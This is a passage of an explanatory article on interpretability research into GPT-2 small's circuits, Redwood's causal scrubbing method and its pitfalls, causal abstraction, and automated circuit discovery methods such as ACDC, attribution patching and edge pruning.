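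The programme's plan implied at least ten projects at a time, but this list has only one full paper on GPT-2 small, a contribution to a study of Go, and Hayman's prototype of an automated search. Other groups may have finished work that they didn't publish. That work could have been useful training, but it can't have added much to what people outside Redwood know about language models.

### The circuits in later research

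The indirect object study left open whether larger models work the same way. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small number of heads with a strong direct effect on the answer. But some of these heads didn't attend to either name, so the larger model probably does something more complicated.

Hanna later helped study how circuits develop during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that an analysis of a small model can still apply after further training and in larger models. The circuit's general procedure carries over, but the particular heads may change and the size of the circuit varies, so researchers couldn't use a list of heads from GPT-2 small to locate the circuit in another model.

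A different method gave a less tidy picture of greater-than. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a second network to imitate GPT-2 small's MLPs. This network had 589,824 simple units, called features, of which only a few dozen were typically active at once. Many of the influential features favoured larger numbers, but some favoured the same range of years whatever the start year was. One of these promoted 62 even after a start year of 90. Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14.

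This doesn't necessarily contradict the original study, which also found that many neurons make the comparison together and none makes it alone. Goodfire chose its features using a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711, whereas Hanna and colleagues averaged over many prompts. The imitation was also rough, with a token accuracy of 59%. Still, the result suggests that the clean pattern in a whole MLP may be the sum of many narrow rules, a possibility the residents' paper had allowed for.

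Researchers were still using indirect object identification in GPT-2 small as a test case in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, with an accuracy of 79.7%. The original study reported 99.3%, but it only checked whether the model ranked the right name above the wrong one, so the later study may have used a stricter measure. In the same month, Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained software agents to search the model's 144 heads for circuits.

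The task is now so well known that it is less reliable for testing such tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which the language model GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit, including the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic and says the S-inhibition heads lower the subject's logit directly, when they actually redirect the name movers' attention. But it is accurate enough that an AI agent asked to find this circuit could recall much of it without running an experiment.

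## Causal scrubbing as a test of explanations

Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing as the test for the residents' serious research. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues set out the method in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft that became Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The latter came out in December 2022, the month the first REMIX residents were due in Berkeley.

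The experimenter swaps internal values that should be interchangeable if an explanation is correct, so the explanation must be precise enough to determine which values those are.

### What a hypothesis consists of

A hypothesis has three parts, which Redwood calls G, I and c.

- **G** is a graph of the model. Its nodes are computations, and its edges show which computations use the output of which others. Researchers may split or merge nodes as they like, provided the graph still gives the same output as the model on every input in the dataset.
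- **I** is the interpretation, usually a much smaller graph. Its nodes compute things a person can describe, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- **c** is the correspondence. It assigns each node of I to its own node of G, and wherever I has an edge, G must have one between the corresponding nodes.

Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant. The correspondence also doesn't specify how the model represents an answer. A researcher who thinks a head signals "a bracket is open" needn't know which vector stands for "open". The test uses a weaker claim, that two inputs with the same answer at a node of I are interchangeable at the corresponding node of G.

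Both graphs usually end by computing the model's loss, a measure of error that is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.

Redwood's introductory example is a model that reads three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, D computes whether at least one of them is, and the third number and component C don't matter.

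### One run of the algorithm

If A carries only whether the first number is greater than 3, its value on the input (5, 6, 7) should work as well as its value on (8, 0, 4). If C doesn't matter, its value on any input should work. The inputs can also differ in anything a component should ignore, such as the second number for A. A single run could go as follows, with the remaining inputs invented.

1. The experimenter draws a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". Only its label enters the final score directly.
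2. For D, the experimenter draws an input that gives the same answer to the question whether at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. This could be (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, the experimenter draws an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 2, 9). For B, the input must agree with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number is greater than 3, so (1, 3, 6) is allowed.
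4. Random inputs supply everything that should be irrelevant. A keeps the 4 but takes its other two numbers from (2, 7, 1), so it runs on (4, 7, 1). B keeps the 3 and might run on (9, 3, 2). C runs on an unrelated input, such as (0, 1, 8).
5. D combines these outputs, and the experimenter computes the loss against the label "true".

The average over many such runs is the scrubbed loss.

B's correct answer was "yes" on the reference input, where the second number is 6, but it is now "no". The hypothesis permits this because D should pass on only whether at least one number is large, and A still detects one. If the model works as described, its prediction stays the same after all these changes. But if A's output also encoded how large the number was, and D used it, replacing 5 with 4 could change the prediction, and the scrubbed loss would tend to rise.

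Each path through the model gets its own copy of the input, which takes a lot of compute. Redwood acknowledged that the number of copies grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation in the worst case.

### Why Redwood swaps values instead of deleting them

In the indirect object study, the researchers disabled heads by setting their outputs to an average. Causal scrubbing instead replaces a component's value with its value on another real input. Redwood argues that this better fits what researchers usually mean when they call a component unimportant, which is that the behaviour doesn't need any information the component's output holds about the particular input. Researchers seldom mean that the model could do without any output from the component.

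The difference shows up when a model has a spare component, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, that takes over when the usual one outputs nothing. Setting the usual component's output to zero then makes that component look unimportant. If the experimenter instead replaces the output with the component's output on another input, the spare can stay inactive while the usual component passes on wrong information, and performance drops.

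Deleting a component can also change a model's score by chance. Suppose a component is irrelevant to the task, but setting it to its average makes the model's numerical guesses larger. The deletion will then look harmful on data where the model already guesses too high, and helpful where it guesses too low.

### Loss recovered

Redwood turns the scrubbed loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

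loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

The baseline represents an explanation that accounts for nothing. If the baseline loss is 1.2, the scrubbed loss 0.5 and the model's own loss 0.2, the score is (1.2 − 0.5) / (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.7, or 70%.

The score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so it isn't a fraction of anything. A scrubbed loss of 1.4 would score −20%, and a scrubbed loss of 0.1 would score 110%, since swaps sometimes improve a model by accident. The score also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.8 instead of 1.2, the same scrubbed loss of 0.5 would score only 50%.

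### Induction heads in a two-layer model

Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by attending to the token that came after the current token's last occurrence, also matter in much larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Crosbie and Shutova, reports that disabling a small share of them in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%, to near chance.

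Redwood studied a small language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Suppose a text has already mentioned "Dursley", which the model reads as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and now reaches "Mrs. Durs". According to the standard account, two heads produce the "ley":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head records at the first "ley" that the token before it was "urs".
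2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" looks for a position with such a record. It finds the first "ley", copies that token and raises its logit.

This account implies that the induction head's queries and values depend only on the tokens at their own positions, and that its keys depend only on the previous-token head. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes how Redwood tested these claims separately and then together.

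The researchers chose texts ending in tokens after which repetition often predicts what comes next well. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160. When they replaced the outputs of its two induction heads with their outputs on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. They used 0.213 as the baseline, so the hypothesis had to account for a difference of 0.053.

| Hypothesis | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
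|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads contribute too, but how their attention varies with the text doesn't matter | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Queries and keys also use the full output of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token; keys as in the 76% version | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
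| The previous-token head also treats certain punctuation and short words differently | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first row shows why causal scrubbing makes all the swaps together. Each part of the standard account recovers at least half of the loss when tested separately, but the parts recover about a third when tested together.

The 76% version came from a guess that the induction heads match more than one token. In the example, "D" and "urs" have occurred before in the same order, which is better evidence that "ley" will follow than "urs" alone.

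Redwood was happy with the 91% but not with the hypothesis behind it, which now left four heads undisturbed. A researcher can always raise the score by leaving more of the model alone. Three of the four heads mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, attending to a copy gives the same result as attending to the token itself. The researchers therefore rewrote each head's output as a sum. One term was the output the head would have if it attended only to the current token, and the other was the remainder. They then swapped only the remainder. This lowered the score by five points but gave a more specific explanation.

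In a comment on Redwood's post, Shlegeris later took these results as proof that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. That is fair for this model. But before the experiment, Redwood had asked some researchers who had written an earlier induction heads paper to guess the first score, and their answers were roughly right. They evidently knew that the standard account left much out, and the experiment measured how much. *Not induction heads created equal* (2025) supports Redwood's refinement in a larger model. Five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B used the context before a repeated token to select which of its earlier successors to attend to.

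### A classifier of balanced parentheses

Redwood's other case study used a transformer trained only to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model had three layers with two heads each and classified 99.99% of random strings correctly.

A string is balanced if it passes two tests. It must contain as many opening as closing parentheses, and, reading from the right, the opening ones must never outnumber the closing ones. The string "())(" passes the first test but fails the second because its rightmost parenthesis is an opening one. Redwood had already analyzed the model by other methods and thought that it applied both tests. In this hypothesis, head 0.0 computes, at each position, the proportion of parentheses from there to the end that are opening ones. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 use this information to check whether the counts are equal, and head 2.1 uses it to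 check whether the string fails the second test at any position.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts, head 2.1 applies the other test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As in the 93% version, with details of how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
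| As in the 93% version, with head 2.1's information separated by position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Baseline: shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The improvement from 88% to 93% came from strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but begin with a closing one. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 treat these strings as unbalanced, so they must be checking more than the counts. The researchers already suspected this, but they couldn't have told from the 88% alone that they had named the wrong feature, because both features give the same answer for nearly all strings.

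The 84% version was also a revision. Head 0.0 gives some attention to the parentheses to the left of its position, and accounting for this raised the score from 77%. The first attempt had assumed that the head attends to nothing there.

More detailed hypotheses scored worse partly because they permit more swaps. Once the researchers separated head 2.1's information by position, the information at each position could come from a different string. Signs of failure at a single position are enough to make the head's output indicate an unbalanced string, so a small error in the hypothesis, repeated over as many as 40 positions, can make a balanced string look unbalanced. The drop from 93% to 72% reflects both real mistakes in the explanation and the way these separate swaps amplify them.

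The 72% looks even less impressive beside a model that ignores its input. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573, less than half the scrubbed model's 1.22. By the formula above, it would recover 87% of the loss. The baseline loss was so high because the original model is very confident and is penalized heavily when the shuffled labels contradict its predictions.

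Redwood conceded that it should have included this comparison but still thought the 72% was meaningful. The scrubbed model keeps the original's confidence, so a few wrong answers raise its loss a lot. Redwood expected it to do much better than the constant guess if its probabilities were recalibrated. The accuracy figures lend this some support, since the scrubbed model classified 82% of the strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get about 74%.

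### How a wrong explanation can pass

Causal scrubbing can't confirm an explanation, because several kinds of mistake permit only harmless swaps, as Redwood Research acknowledged.

If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test can't show which one a component detects. Suppose the texts about France in a dataset are also the only ones in French. The hypothesis that a component detects the topic then permits the same swaps as the hypothesis that it detects the language. The test also depends on finding suitable inputs. A hypothesis may permit swaps only between texts with a certain name at three exact positions, and if only one text in the dataset fits, no swap is possible.

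An explanation can also be true but too vague. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tried the method on small artificial programs they had written, so they knew how each one worked. One program took two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and computed whether 1/x₀ was less than 1/x₁. For positive numbers, this is equivalent to x₀ being greater than x₁. A hypothesis with a single node computing whether x₀ is greater than x₁ passed perfectly, although the program never compares the two numbers directly. A Redwood researcher replied that the test can distinguish such procedures if the hypothesis breaks them into steps. For example, a hypothesis that spells out one sorting method should fail on a model that uses another.

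A more serious problem is that errors can cancel, because loss recovered compares averages. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on half its inputs and 0.9 on the rest, and scrubbing reverses the two. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the hypothesis scores 100%, even though the scrubbed model behaves differently on every input. Scheurer and colleagues found that wrong hypotheses passed this way mainly when the original model did its task imperfectly, since some of the swaps could then improve its performance.

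A false hypothesis can even make a model look far better than it is. Redwood's researchers devised a game in which a model must guess a bit, 0 or 1, that it cannot work out. On easy rounds, a correct guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a correct guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" always scores 0. The best strategy is to guess on easy rounds, for an average of 0.5, and say "I don't know" on hard ones. If easy and hard rounds are equally common, the model averages 0.25 points per round.

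Suppose someone claims that the model guesses on easy rounds but gives the correct answer on hard ones. When the reference is a hard round, the experimenter must draw a round that has the same output under this hypothesis. Half the time this is another hard round, and the model outputs "I don't know". The other half of the time it is an easy round where the model's guess matches the correct bit in the reference round, so the scrubbed model earns 10. Hard rounds now average 5. Easy rounds drop to 0.25, because "I don't know" replaces half of the guesses. The overall average is 2.625, more than ten times the model's real score, even though the model still can't work out the bit.

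The hypothesis supplied the information about the right answer through the choice of inputs. Real explanations can also score too well in less contrived ways. If an explanation of the indirect object circuit left out the negative name movers, causal scrubbing would treat their output as irrelevant and replace it with their output on a random input. Those heads normally work against the right answer, so replacing their output could improve the model's performance and hide the fact that the explanation also omits something the model needs. Sampling inputs independently can also improve performance. If two error terms are always equal and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Drawing them from separate inputs reduces this to 2, so the scrubbed model is less noisy than the real one.

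Causal scrubbing can be useful even if it misses some mistakes, and it did well on a simpler trial. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that added four digits in a fixed order, and 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Hypotheses with the correct order, or with only the first two digits swapped, had essentially no error. The error grew as the proposed order differed more from the real one. Redwood had supplied its code and REMIX materials for the project. The researchers still considered the method highly valuable.

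### Redwood's replies

Comparing the two models' outputs on each input before averaging would prevent cancellation. In the discussion of the artificial programs, a defender of the method objected that researchers often want to explain an average, such as why a model does well on its test data. A model's output also contains random interference between its features. An explanation could identify the mechanism responsible for the good average and still fail an input-by-input comparison because it didn't reproduce that interference. The objection is reasonable for questions about average performance, but it is much less help to someone looking for a behaviour that appears on one input in a million, because such a behaviour hardly affects the average.

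Redwood Research preferred to let an opponent attack the hypothesis. The opponent would restrict the permitted swaps by adding whatever detail to the hypothesis changed the score most. If the hypothesis already included everything relevant, no addition should make much difference. In the guessing game, the opponent could require that hard rounds be swapped only with other hard rounds, and the extra points would disappear. Shlegeris later noticed that this amounts to choosing the set of permitted swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst.

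Redwood had no complete procedure for this. An opponent may want to redraw the model's graph in a way that doesn't fit the original hypothesis, and nobody knew how to combine two such hypotheses. The Alignment Research Center had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it.

The score also depends on which inputs researchers draw together. By default, all the unimportant inputs to one component come from the same random example, but different components use different examples. Drawing every input separately would make the test stricter, because it destroys more of the correlations normally present between inputs. Redwood considered several such rules reasonable and thought that each tested a slightly different hypothesis. Two scores are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same rule for both.

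The scores must also share a baseline to be comparable, and those from the two case studies don't. The 35% score for induction heads corresponds to a scrubbed loss of about 0.194 and uses a baseline in which only the two induction heads receive the wrong information. With a hypothetical baseline loss of 1.0, the same experiment would have scored 96%. The scores of 35% and 72% therefore don't show that Redwood understood the parentheses classifier twice as well as the induction heads.

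A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret about the research was having thought he could interpret these percentages: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He thought a score of about 95% would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct. A lower score could mean that an explanation was mostly right but lacked minor details, or that it was too incomplete to be useful. He still considered the method the most reasonable measure anyone had proposed. The low scores later helped persuade Redwood to leave interpretability.

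The scores can at least rank hypotheses about the same model under the same test. The rise from 35% to 89% is good evidence that the induction heads use more than the standard account describes, but it doesn't show how useful the 89% hypothesis is.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers at Stanford had already developed a similar test, called causal abstraction. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces it to proposals by Beckers and Halpern in 2019 and applications by Geiger and others from 2020 onwards. Researchers using it also pair parts of a network with the variables of a simpler model and swap internal values between inputs. Unlike in causal scrubbing, they look for swaps that should change the answer, and check that it changes as the simpler model predicts.

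In the example with three numbers, a researcher could start from (5, 1, 7), for which at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, and replace A's value with its value on (2, 0, 4). In the simpler model, A's answer becomes "no" and B's answer is already "no", so the result changes from true to false. If the network's answer doesn't change too, something in the proposed pairing is wrong.

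Causal scrubbing compares the scrubbed model's performance with the original's, without making such a prediction about a changed answer or using the output of the interpretation itself. But it gives every path through the model a separate input, which allows some swaps that causal abstraction doesn't. A researcher who compared the two methods in the discussion under Redwood's post thought they might still accept and reject mostly the same hypotheses, though he was unsure how often they would disagree.

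The early Stanford work also scored explanations differently, by the size of the largest set of inputs on which the simpler model predicted every result correctly. An explanation can't reach 100% on this measure through cancellation, because a gain on one input doesn't offset a failure on another. But an explanation that is slightly wrong everywhere may score very badly, even if it is right about most of what the network does.

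Neither method produces a hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab calls this a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong pairings may miss a real structure. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the theory and offers it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

### How robust are measures of faithfulness?

Most researchers adopted neither test as a standard. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations, which made it hard to measure progress or compare techniques. Redwood had made nearly the same complaint two years earlier. Shlegeris thought people avoided causal scrubbing partly because it was a nuisance to implement and partly because it made their explanations look bad. Explanations of very small networks have done better. One researcher who wrote his own version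 of causal scrubbing reports that a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, held up quite well.

Researchers still usually evaluate published circuits by some form of faithfulness, which has weaknesses similar to those of loss recovered. The result depends on what replaces the rest of the model, and matching the full model on average doesn't show that a circuit contains the right parts, as the smaller circuit for indirect objects had already illustrated.

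*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the idea of a circuit into a set of statistical tests and applies them to circuits that others had published. A circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions passed the test for minimality. But for two of the published circuits, the researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. A high faithfulness score could not have revealed that those connections were unnecessary, because the score was nearly the same with or without them.

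## Automated circuit discovery

Tracing a circuit by hand takes several researchers a long time, and much of the work is repetitive. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections if a head's queries, keys and values are counted separately, too many to test by hand. Redwood Research wanted more examples from REMIX partly to help "support or automate" such research.

The best-known tool of this kind is ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect object study, and four colleagues presented it in April 2023 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

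### ACDC's link to REMIX

ACDC had other links to Redwood besides Oliver Hayman's prototype and the support from REMIX. According to a footnote in the paper, four of the five authors did part of the work there. The acknowledgements mention an early tool by Haoxing Du and conversations with Shlegeris, and credit Nate Thomas with the name. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) go further and place much of the work within the residency.

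The ACDC paper lists one of its five authors as independent and the others as affiliated with two British universities or the research group FAR AI. It identifies none of them as a REMIX resident. The connection to REMIX therefore isn't evidence that a team of newcomers invented ACDC in a month.

### How ACDC works

Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three stages. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a measure of success. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLPs or into single neurons. Finally, they patch connections until they have removed all the unnecessary ones. ACDC automates only the last stage, so people must still supply the graph and the prompts. Each prompt needs an altered version in which the behaviour is absent. In the indirect object task, the altered version contains three unrelated names.

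The search then goes as follows.

1. ACDC runs the altered prompts through the model and stores what every component outputs.
2. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component it tests the incoming connections one at a time, beginning with those from the latest layers.
3. To test a connection, it feeds the receiving component the sender's stored value from the altered prompt. Other components still receive the sender's current output.
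4. It measures how far the predictions are from those of the full model. If removing the connection increases this distance by less than a threshold, τ, the removal is permanent. Otherwise ACDC restores the connection.
5. Whatever remains after the last test is the circuit.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the full model G gives token t the probability p(t), and the reduced model H gives it q(t), then

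D(G‖H) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), where the sum runs over all tokens.

The divergence is zero when the two models give exactly the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. If H′ is the reduced model without the connection under test, ACDC removes the connection when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ,

with both divergences averaged over the prompts.

KL divergence works for any next-token prediction, without a list of right and wrong answers. Logit difference is a poor guide for a search because, unlike KL divergence, it rewards a circuit for outperforming the model. When an early version of ACDC was used to maximise the logit difference on indirect objects, the value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, compared with about 3.55 in the original study. A circuit that scores 5.0 does the task better than GPT-2 small, so it can't accurately describe how GPT-2 small does it.

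Causal scrubbing inspired ACDC. Each circuit that ACDC tests is a very simple causal scrubbing hypothesis, in which a connection either matters completely or doesn't matter at all. All the connections that don't matter take their values from the same altered prompt, so each test takes less compute because the model doesn't need a separate copy of the input for every path. But the search can't produce a claim such as "this head passes on only whether a bracket is open", which is the kind of claim causal scrubbing was meant to test.

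### An example with five connections

Suppose a model has one attention head, A, and one later MLP, M. It completes "The capital of France is" with either "Paris" or "Rome", and gives "Paris" a probability of 90%. The altered prompt replaces "France" with "Spain", and the model then gives each answer a probability of 50%. The numbers are invented.

| Connection under test | "Paris" without it | KL divergence | Increase | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.05 |
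|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M to output | 55% | 0.293 | 0.293 | keep | keep |
| A to output | 88% | 0.002 | 0.002 | remove | remove |
| A to M | 60% | 0.226 | 0.224 | keep | keep |
| Input to M | 83% | 0.020 | 0.018 | keep | remove |
| Input to A, with input to M still in place | 60% | 0.226 | 0.224 | keep | – |
| Input to A, without input to M | 50% | 0.368 | 0.348 | – | keep |

In the second row, for example, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.88) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.12), or about 0.002. ACDC removes this connection under both thresholds. The later tests start from the model without it, so the increase in the third row is 0.224 rather than 0.226.

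With τ = 0.05, the circuit is a simple chain from the input through A and M to the output. A researcher might conclude that A finds the country and M turns it into a capital. With τ = 0.01, the circuit also connects the input directly to M, so M gets some of its information about the country without A. Both circuits are correct results of the algorithm, and the researcher has to decide whether a drop from 88% to 83% is worth explaining.

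The threshold also applies to each removal separately, so small losses can add up. If a thousand removals each passed the test by adding just under 0.05, the divergence would reach nearly 50.

### Tests on known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested whether ACDC could rediscover five known circuits. Three came from earlier research on language models: one identifies indirect objects, one handles greater-than comparisons, and one, in a small model, fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The other two were in tiny transformers built with Tracr, a program that turns written instructions into a working network, so the correct circuits were known for certain. One of these transformers reverses a list, and the other computes what proportion of the symbols so far are x's.

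Their most quoted result concerns greater-than, the behaviour that Hanna and colleagues had studied during REMIX. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the hand-made circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. The version of the hand-made circuit used for the comparison has 262 connections, so ACDC found about a quarter of them. The run used the difference in probability between right and wrong years as its metric instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585.

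A single run can look good because of a lucky threshold, so the researchers varied the threshold and recorded the share of the hand-made circuit's connections that ACDC kept and the share of all other connections that it wrongly kept. They plotted one rate against the other and summarised the results by the area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. They compared ACDC with adapted versions of two older methods. Subnetwork Probing trains a set of switches that turn components on or off, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a quick estimate of their effect.

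| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Tracr, proportion of x's | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

ACDC did best on all three language tasks, though its lead over Subnetwork Probing was small. (On the two Tracr tasks, whose outputs aren't probabilities, the methods used another measure of distance.)

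The researchers also tested the methods on networks with shuffled parameters. These networks can no longer do the task, so any circuit that seems to do it is spurious. The two older methods were somewhat more likely than ACDC to find spurious circuits.

ACDC also helped another group study a new question: how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the resulting circuit, information about the name passed through the word "is", which isn't an obvious place to look. The group then confirmed this route by checking where the heads attend in the unaltered model.

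### Where ACDC fails

The results depend heavily on choices the researcher must make. With the probability difference used for the 68 connections, ACDC's score on greater-than fell from 0.853 to 0.461. The researchers drew their curves pessimistically between the thresholds they tried, which lowers such scores, but the drop is still large. The replacement value matters as much. When removed connections carried zeros instead of values from an altered prompt, ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, but its score on indirect objects fell from 0.869 to 0.539. Neither replacement is best for every task, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour has no known circuit to test them against.

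ACDC also misses components that work against the right answer. On the indirect object identification task, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit of nine heads, all of which were among the 26 in the hand-made circuit. It left out the negative name movers, which appeared when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.00398. But that circuit had 443 connections and included several heads that the original study never mentioned. When the search used logit difference as its metric, it didn't find the negative heads at any threshold.

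Redundancy causes a different error. Suppose that heads x and y both output 1, and that a later MLP computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y).

The result is 1 if either head, x or y, is active. ACDC first replaces x with 0. The result is still 1, so ACDC removes x. Replacing y would now change the result to 0, so it keeps y. The circuit therefore contains only one of the two heads the model uses, and which one depends on the order of testing. HISP finds neither, because a slight change to either head alone doesn't change the result. This is a simplified version of the problem that the backup name movers posed for Wang and colleagues.

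The hand-made circuits are also imperfect standards. Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues listed individual connections by joining every head in one class to every head in the next. This gave 1,041 connections, some of which may do nothing.

The Python task shows that a circuit can closely match the one people found by hand and still usually get the task wrong. The hand-made circuit had 37 connections, and one ACDC run gave a very similar circuit of 34. The full model has an average logit difference of 0.48 in favor of the correct variable name. The hand-made circuit scores −1.6 and ACDC's circuit −1.7, so both usually rank a wrong name higher, even though ACDC has its highest score, 0.982, on this task. A larger ACDC circuit with 98 connections, found using logit difference, did favor the correct name, by 0.32.

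Finally, ACDC is slow. The coarse search for the nine heads took eight minutes on one graphics processor, but searches that separated queries, keys and values and kept more of the model could take hours. ACDC has to run the model separately for each connection, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A model with 13 billion parameters has about 3.9 million connections.

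### Attribution patching

Conmy soon helped develop a much faster method that estimates the effect of patching each connection without actually patching it (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*).

Suppose a connection carries the value 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the altered one, and that near the original value each extra unit raises the logit difference by 0.1. Patching should then raise it by about 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. In general,

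estimated effect = (altered value − original value) × slope of the measure at the original value.

Real connections carry vectors, so the calculation sums such products over all the vector entries. One forward run on each of the two prompts supplies all the values, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes slopes during training, supplies all the slopes. These three passes replace tens of thousands of runs. In this method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), researchers then rank the connections by the size of the estimate and keep as many as they want.

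KL divergence doesn't work in this version. Before any patching, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its slope is also zero, so every connection would get a score of zero.

EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This is surprising because its estimates are poor. In the small Python model, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching and were on average about twice the true size. EAP probably did well anyway because a ranking can be useful even if the numbers behind it are wrong. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then applying ACDC to what is left, which gave better results on the Python task.

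The estimate assumes that an effect grows in a straight line, which fails badly when a component responds sharply to large changes but not to small ones. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways in which attribution patching overlooks important components. They corrected for both and gave a method for bounding the probability that something important is still missing. Another remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope at several points between the two prompts instead of relying on the slope at one end. This takes a few more runs.

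*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which Hanna co-wrote, introduced EAP-IG and provides strong evidence against scoring a method by its overlap with hand-made circuits. On the indirect-object task, the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the known components recovered none of the model's performance. On the greater-than task, the equivalent circuit recovered 51%. High overlap can be misleading because one missing connection can disable a circuit that looks nearly complete.

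### Edge pruning

A third approach treats the search as a training problem. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every connection a dial z between 0 and 1. The receiving component gets

z × (original value) + (1 − z) × (altered value).

Training adjusts only the dials and leaves the model's parameters fixed. It aims to keep the KL divergence from the full model low while a penalty pushes more and more dials towards 0. At the end, each dial becomes exactly 0 or 1. Because training adjusts all the dials together, it can account for how connections depend on one another, whereas EAP scores each connection as if the rest of the model were intact.

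Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on indirect objects with 30 sentence templates, removing about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's connections in each case.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5 h 13 min | – | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 3 h 24 min |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 min | 0.20 | 51 min |

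Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits both do worse than chance here. The three methods differ much less on a version with a single template, which Conmy and colleagues had used, so much of ACDC's early success may reflect how uniform its test sentences were.

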